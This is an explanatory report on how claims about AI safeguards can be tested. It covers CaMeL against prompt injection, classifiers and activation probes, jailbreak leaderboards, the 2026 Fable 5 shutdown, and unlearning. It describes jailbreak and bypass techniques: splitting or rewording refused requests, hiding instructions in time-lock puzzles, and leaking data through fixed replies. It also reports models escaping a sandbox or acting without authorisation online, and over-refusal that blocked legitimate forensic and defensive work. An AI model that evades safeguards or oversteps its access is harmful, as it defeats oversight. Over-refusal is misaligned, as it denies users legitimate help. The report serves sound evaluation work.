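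Refusing more often would hurt people with legitimate requests. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026 the main cloud model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data, delaying the company's response to a break-in. Stricter refusals would make such delays more common, but they would not slow an intruder using an open-weight model whose refusals had been removed.

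## Claims that rest on filters and restrictions around the model

The wrapper around a model can contain safeguards that block a request that gets past the model's trained refusals. Some are fixed restrictions, such as cutting the model off from the internet. These apply whatever the request means, so a developer can show that they hold by inspecting the software. Others are classifiers, which estimate whether a request or an answer is harmful. Classifiers make mistakes, so the developer can only report how often they err and how much effort people have needed to get past them.

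### Restrictions that ignore meaning

Suppose M2's developer sells a customer-service version whose software accepts only five replies from the model, such as "Your parcel is on its way", and discards anything else. Even an attacker with complete control over the model can't get malware out of this product, because none of the five replies contains any. The developer can show this without 3,000 trials, but someone has to read the code that checks the replies and confirm that no other code sends the model's text to users.

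The same reasoning applies to tools. A model with no access to a payment system can't make payments, and one on a computer with no network connection can't contact a server. These are cases of "cannot" in the ordinary engineering sense, but the restriction has to cover every route. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) that still permits email. An attacker who hides instructions in a document could get the model to email out confidential data in a plausible message.

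An attacker who controlled the model could still use the five replies as a code to leak information. Each reply can carry about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), so a random eight-character password made of letters and digits would take 21 replies. The developer can therefore claim that the product can't output malware, but not that it can't leak a password.

The software that restricts a model can also have flaws. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, mentions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that one developer's experimental model combined several software exploits to escape its sandbox. The better a model is at hacking, the more carefully its developer has to check the sandbox.

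### What CaMeL guarantees

Most AI agents would be useless if limited to five replies. They have to read emails and web pages that anyone could have written, then act on what they find. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses fixed restrictions to protect such agents against prompt injection.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the facts the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the program. It labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a written policy before each use of a tool.

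Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker has posted a message there instructing AI agents to forward the company's files. The message can at most make the quarantined model return a wrong address, because that model can't add a step to the plan. The address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source, so a policy against messaging untrusted recipients will block the email. The policy would also block an email to Bob's real address, unless the developer provides a way to approve it.

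CaMeL therefore guarantees that text from outsiders can't add instructions and that no value reaches a tool if the policy forbids it, but not that the values are correct. If the policy allows untrusted text in the body of an email, an attacker can still get the agent to send Bob the wrong time. CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted, so it doesn't stop a user who asks for malware.

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to express a rule such as "every security incident must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan into a simplified map of everything it could do and searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. Because the map is simplified, the software may reject some safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that plans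 written in a form of Python are also hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

### How classifiers work

No fixed rule can separate a request for help with a vaccine from one for help with a weapon when both use the same words. To tell them apart, developers use classifiers, which score how likely a text is to be harmful. The wrapper blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developer sets.

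An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic whose output classifier updates its score after every token, so harmless answers aren't delayed. Either type can miss an attack that is obvious from the whole conversation. For example, if the user's request assigns the name "food flavourings" to a dangerous chemical, the answer looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't read the request. An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together.

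Activation classifiers use the model's internal activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in that activity, aᵢ, by a weight wᵢ learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

The constant b sets the starting point. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the numbers it uses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations. Early versions of such probes can be too sensitive to a single word, so the researchers trained theirs on scores averaged over 16 tokens.

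Lowering any classifier's threshold for blocking requests stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier catches 95 of these and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. That is about 5,000 harmless requests, or 98% of everything it blocks. Many of them will come from biologists and security researchers, whose work most resembles what the classifier is meant to block.

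OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can also block harmless requests, which users can retry on a less capable model. A filter that blocked every request would never miss an attack, so anyone judging a filter needs to know how often it blocks harmless requests as well as how often it misses attacks.

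### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of household chemicals and restricts advice on purifying controlled ones. They had a language model write requests and answers of both kinds, then translate, rephrase and disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. They trained the classifiers on these examples.

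To test a prototype protected by a classifier, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. The jailbreak had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them got all ten answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but a fault in the software around the classifier had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. Testers therefore need to attack the complete service.

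The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. The model refused more than 95% of the attacks with classifiers and 14% without them. This version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems, so a developer can't cite them together as evidence for one claim.

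Later attackers found two weaknesses in this design. They scattered the pieces of a request through harmless material for the model to put back together, or they got the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks can make the model much less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. The difference between these two scores suggests that an attacker could find an attack that harms the model's performance less.

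Cunningham and colleagues compared the old design with three new ones. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
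|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the last system, a probe checks everything that Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes and passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. This works better than combining two classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier. Testers spent about 1,736 hours testing the system. The one serious attack took 30 hours to find, and no attack got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail.

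The fall in cost is large and easy to verify, but the improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last system were no better than the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The results also depend on the testers' skill. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the third row, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody in its bounty programme broke that system, and readers could easily have concluded that it was unbreakable.

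### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Developers usually test their own filters, each in its own way. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies, through each company's API and with its safeguards in place. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

The test started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Combining these at random produced 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with little innocent use, and half stated a harmful aim more openly.

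Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if it succeeded on at least half. Finally, they ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%). An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed.

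| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, so an attacker didn't need to find a rare flaw.

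The dollar figures need more care, because FAR.AI calculated them in two ways. It got $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. It found none for the other two models, so it estimated a minimum cost from the 1,000 failed attacks, using the same reasoning as the earlier formula for a run of failures. A second estimate puts all four models on the same basis, includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and allows for near-identical jailbreaks. For a typical domain, this gives $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, still far below $14,200.

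FAR.AI's data don't fully support its announcement. The announcement gives $24 as the price of a jailbreak for Grok's weakest domain, cyber, but the fuller estimate for that domain is $206. It also says $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. But the technical report records no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in either search, although the expert's attacks had produced ten for Grok 4.3. Random search found none in biology for any of the four models.

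### What the zeros leave out

FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence about people who reuse known tricks, but weak evidence about people who keep adjusting an attack until it works.

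In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), AI4I, a research institute, tried adaptive attacks on Fable 5 and the related Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The strongest attack succeeded on 6.1% of the requests with Fable 5 and 11.5% with Opus 4.8. AI4I reports that the attacking model's successes came within one or two rounds of refinement and without human help. These results don't contradict FAR.AI's, because an attack that works on 6% of requests is far from universal. Which result matters more depends on the harm, since making a weapon may require dozens of correct answers and some other crimes require only one.

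The cost figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. M2's developer assumes a non-expert with a budget of $1,000, which is several times the cost of the search that broke Grok 4.5, but that person would first have to build or obtain the tools. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. It cites recent research that jailbreaks reduce newer models' abilities less, so a developer shouldn't rely on a jailbroken model giving wrong answers.

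The automated graders were another source of error. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the graders had missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. FAR.AI may therefore have undercounted the jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. The zeros for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 look more reliable, because the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in the 200 responses they checked from those two models.

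FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard. A model that fails lacks defences that competitors already use, but passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. Fable 5 illustrates the difference. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic then addressed. FAR.AI tested it two weeks after it returned to the market.

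### How long it takes an expert

The AI Security Institute gives skilled people time to adapt their attacks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and these produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The time needed to find one has increased. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

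That is a fortyfold improvement, but only in biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute, Davies (2025) gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quotes its biology result to suggest that the whole service is hard to break misleads its readers.

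More capable models aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. Across the models in one public competition, the institute found that general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

Recent cyber results are similar. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and could not verify OpenAI's final fix. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive grey-box access, which ordinary users lack. FAR.AI found no jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol a few days after that launch. OpenAI may have fixed the ones it knew about, and FAR.AI's static attacks were probably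 much weaker than the institute's.

These times apply only to the first person to find a jailbreak, since others can copy it until the developer blocks it. Developers can block jailbreaks of a wrapper around the model, which is an advantage over relying on refusals in published weights. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and it continues to search after release. A claim about a filter should therefore state both how long experts took to break it and how quickly the developer fixes known failures.

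Results from different testers can be compared only roughly, because testers define success differently. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of requests in a domain, while Anthropic looked for answers to all eight questions in at least half the normal detail. In its proposal for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework yet for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

### What theory rules out

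Several researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. Glukhov and colleagues, in *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023), argue that an attacker can divide a forbidden task into permitted parts. A person who wants a malicious program could ask separately for code that lists files, code that encrypts a file and code that sends a message, then combine them without the model's help. Each part has ordinary uses, so a filter that checks each answer separately has no basis for blocking any of them.

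The argument depends on the attacker knowing how to divide the task and combine the results. That is a reasonable assumption for a programmer, but much less so for the novices whom filters are mainly meant to stop. The argument also depends on nobody connecting the requests. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or companies. A fixed restriction on single answers has the same weakness if the permitted answers are useful parts of something harmful.

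Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to establish a different limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main proof concerns input filters that run much faster than the model they protect. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that can't be opened without a certain amount of computation. The attacker puts a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choice of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough computing power to open the puzzle and follow the instruction. The filter has too little to open it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

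The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. It also requires a model that solves the puzzle and follows the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They therefore show that no fast input filter can protect every possible model, but not how well a particular filter protects a particular model. The proof covers only filters that treat the model as a black box, so it doesn't apply to activation probes, which read the model's internal activity.

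A second proof covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is itself hard to detect. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. Instructions for making a nerve agent are much easier to recognise, unless the model has disguised them.

Developers want filters that cost a small fraction of what the model costs, so the filter is usually less capable than the model. The AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or code that the system monitoring it doesn't understand. A developer that upgrades its model but keeps the old classifier could therefore weaken its protection.

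These proofs rule out a promise that a filter will stop every harmful use, but they don't refute a bounded claim such as M2's.

### When another route has no filter

In January 2026, there was an outcry over people using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. X, the social network that Grok is built into, restricted image editing through Grok's account there. The restriction may have worked as intended for that account, but anyone could still produce such images with the separate Grok app and website.

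Wrappers often miss some routes to a model because companies sell the same model in many forms. M2 might be available through a website, a phone app, a programming interface and a cloud company that resells it, each with its own software. According to the AI Security Institute, interfaces that lack some of the usual safeguards make a system easier to attack. Someone checking a claim about M2 should ask for a list of every route to the model, including older versions and business accounts with special terms, and send the same test requests through each one. The claim about M2 covers chat and the programming interface, so it may still be true if the cloud company runs M2 without the filters, but an attacker could avoid the filters by becoming the cloud company's customer.

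## A tested claim: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same weights in two forms, which shows how much a model's filters can hold back. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later, the US government restricted both forms over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

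### What Anthropic claimed at launch

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "safe for general use" and said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the new safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models claims more precisely that Fable 5 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. It argues that the classifiers catch hacking requests, which Opus 4.8 then answers instead. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work by then.

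The classifiers had a lot to hold back. The system card compares Mythos 5, without safeguards, to Opus 4.8:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Found a new way to corrupt a program's memory (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Share of the steps towards a full exploit completed (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Wrote a working exploit for a flaw in Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |

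Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Fable 5 at reproducing known flaws but much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to point out simple flaws therefore helps an attacker much less than one that gets it to write exploits.

Anthropic conceded at launch that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. The system card adds that the classifiers should withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts".

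### The testing behind the claim

The launch announcement mentions a bug bounty that produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, most of that effort went into attacking Opus 4.8 fitted with similar safeguards. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. A smaller, private contest targeted Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, both of which would help a real attacker.

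Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both. It had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a hacking task. It succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually complete, so the low score reflects the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. This is better evidence than the bounty, though the tasks were short and some had legitimate uses.

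Outside testers had mixed results. One unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful answers to single requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the launch version, then used Opus 4.8, with safeguards nearly identical to Fable 5's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

Within a few hours, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, its testers extended the jailbreak so that the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack with tools, though they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the time taken was not a measure of the safeguards' robustness. On launch day, the head of its testing team publicly described "substantial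 progress" towards a universal jailbreak (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)).

The institute succeeded where the partner recorded zero successes largely because it adapted its attack to the model, while the partner used fixed attacks. FAR.AI also used fixed attacks when it later failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's "several days" claim specified the attackers and the time but not what counted as a successful attack, so whether the institute refuted it depends on the definition. If one harmful answer is enough, the classifiers failed within hours, before the launch, but if success requires a jailbreak that reliably completes long attacks, they were still holding.

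### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, also tested the new model. Its researchers found a way to get security information that the safeguards should have blocked, and the company told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

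On 12 June, at about 1 p.m. Washington time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as exporting it, even inside the United States. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. the company had shut off both models for everyone, because it could not check users' nationality.

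The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the technique described in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly flagged more coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reportedly says Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

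### What the two sides disagreed about

The dispute was partly about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied this. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had publicly conceded on launch day that a jailbreak could happen, but it says the government explicitly approved the release. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome.

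The technical disagreement is easier to assess. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If so, anyone who learned the workaround would have had something close to Mythos 5. An official also told Axios that other models were not comparable threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. The distinction is reasonable because the same hole in a filter matters more when the model behind it is more dangerous.

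Anthropic's account of the evidence is much milder. On the night of the shutdown, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had seen the technique identify a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said it had then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

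This is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It is weaker evidence about the technique. Weak and strong models will both find simple flaws, so testing a jailbreak only on code with such flaws can't show what the strong model would find in harder code. A better test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. In its post, Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no "Mythos-level" abilities, but doesn't describe such a test.

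Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She wrote, "It's not a jailbreak," arguing that the researchers had asked for help that defenders need (Ma, 2026). She has said that Anthropic isn't paying her (Willison, 2026). In the broad sense of the word, though, it was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused a direct request to check code for security problems and then complied when the researchers reworded it. Moussouris's stronger point is that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so preventing it from finding flaws also prevents it from repairing them.

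She also predicted that Anthropic could not "meaningfully" fix the problem and that trying would make the model worse for defenders (Kahn, 2026, in *‘Fix this code’*). The new classifier blocked the reported technique, but its extra false alarms made the model worse for defenders, as she had predicted.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic does not go that far. It says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If the signatories are right, the government had little to fear from the jailbreak, but Anthropic also had less reason to put such strict filters on Fable 5. The Firefox results suggest that the signatories understated the difference, at least between Mythos-class models and Opus 4.8.

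### The safety margin

Anthropic argues that Amazon's technique got past the classifiers without reaching anything they were meant to protect. Requests range from plainly harmless ones, such as debugging a website, to plainly harmful ones, such as writing ransomware. If the classifiers blocked only requests that were likely to be harmful, a small mistake could let a harmful one through. Anthropic therefore set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any previous model.

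A minor jailbreak gets an answer that is inside the margin and unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The exploit demonstration fits that category less well than the rest of Amazon's findings. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block. Anthropic treats finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk work, which the classifiers may allow. It treats exploit development as high-risk and intends to block it for all Fable 5 users. Results from weaker models suggest the demonstration may well have been trivial, but according to Anthropic's list, the classifiers should have blocked that kind of output.

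A safety margin also makes reports of jailbreaks harder to interpret. A service with a wider margin blocks more harmless requests, so there are more ways to "bypass" it without gaining anything dangerous. A developer that reports a successful bypass should therefore say what the attacker obtained.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to make such comparisons easier. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores on four criteria to get a provisional level. They can then raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

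Anthropic doesn't give a score for Amazon's finding, but the public evidence supports a rough one:

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond tools they already have? | None, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work? | Above zero if it worked on several kinds of flaw |
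| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Probably high for prompting, though the researchers added manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | High, especially once the press had described it |

Scoring stops if the capability gain is zero, so on Anthropic's evidence the finding is CJS-0, however easy the technique was to find and use. If the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, the finding would belong near the top of the scale. The two sides could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on the other three criteria.

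The score also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring the gain against existing tools makes sense when an attacker could use another model instead. But Wallace and colleagues warned that many small gains can add up. This scoring also rewards assessors who test a jailbreak only on easy targets. Assessors should try a jailbreak on the hardest tasks the underlying model can do before scoring it zero.

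### What changed by September

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again had identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for any user. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. By September, a more capable model thus gave anyone who asked much of what Amazon's researchers had to reword a request to get in June.

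This complicates comparisons between the two versions. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic rejected one because the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which the company's rules now allow. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model. In three of the four, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's answers. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well alone, but doesn't report testing this.

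The September system card reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. A critical jailbreak has to be broad, easy to find and easy to use on a highly capable model, so that finding doesn't rule out less serious ones. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its launch, but Anthropic disputed the claim (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

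Anthropic also repeated its claim that the public model gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That claim is harder to defend for Fable 5.1, which without safeguards produced at least a crash in 78.7% of OSS-Fuzz trials, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in the June tests. If the service now lets users search source code for flaws, they may get some of that advantage. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, scored 79.4%, so the advantage would not be unique to Fable 5.1.

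### True of the service, false of the weights

On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". That is false of the model's weights, which are the same as Mythos 5's. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5, running without cyber safeguards and with internet access, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have the same model.

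As a statement about the service, the claim is probably true for nearly everyone. A user who asks for an exploit gets an answer from Opus 4.8 or none, and Amazon's researchers don't appear to have obtained anything that weaker models couldn't provide. The claim is less certain for experts who can keep trying for several days. The AI Security Institute got answers about exploiting flaws and some steps of an attack, but it didn't specify in its published summary whether these went beyond what other models could do. Its finding could therefore be a more serious challenge to the claim than Amazon's, although Amazon's led to the shutdown.

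The word "unique" also makes the sentence easier to defend over time. The sentence stays true even if Fable 5 helps with many attacks, as long as some other model helps just as much. When a competitor matches Mythos 5, the sentence will be true even of the weights, although they will be no less dangerous.

Anthropic could have made a claim that outsiders could test. With invented figures, it might read:

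> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, a professional security tester using the Fable 5 service, with its classifiers running, will need more than five days to complete any of 20 listed hacking tasks that the same person could not complete with Opus 4.8.

One tester who completed such a task in four days would refute this claim. Amazon's report would refute it only if one of the flaws its researchers found was beyond Opus 4.8's capabilities.

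## Claims that knowledge was removed after training

Filters left Claude Fable 5's weights as dangerous as Mythos 5's. A developer that wants safer weights, either to publish them or to limit the harm if they are stolen, can try to erase the dangerous knowledge from a copy of the model. But in most tests so far, this process, called unlearning, has hidden the knowledge and left it recoverable.

### How developers unlearn

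Unlearning usually starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, such as research on enhanced pathogens. The retain set covers what it should keep, such as general biology. The developer then fine-tunes the model to minimise a combined score:

forget loss + α × retain loss

The retain loss rises when the model gets worse at ordinary text, and α sets the weight given to that loss. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three common methods in this form. They differ mainly in the forget loss.

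The simplest method, gradient difference, pushes down the likelihood of the unwanted text:

forget loss = average of log P(text)

P is the probability that the model gives to the text. The logarithm has no lower limit, so cutting the probability from 1% to 0.01% earns as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training can therefore go on damaging the model long after it has stopped producing the text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this by comparing the new probability with the original one:

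forget loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (P_new / P_old)^β)

If β is 1, cutting the probability to a hundredth of its original value lowers the loss by about 1.37. Cutting it by another factor of 100 lowers the loss by only 0.02, so training pushes the model less as the probability falls.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles the model's internal activity instead:

forget loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖²

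Here h is the list of activation values at one layer, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its size. The retain loss keeps h close to its original value on harmless text. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) observe in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model treated with RMU writes gibberish when it detects a hazardous topic.

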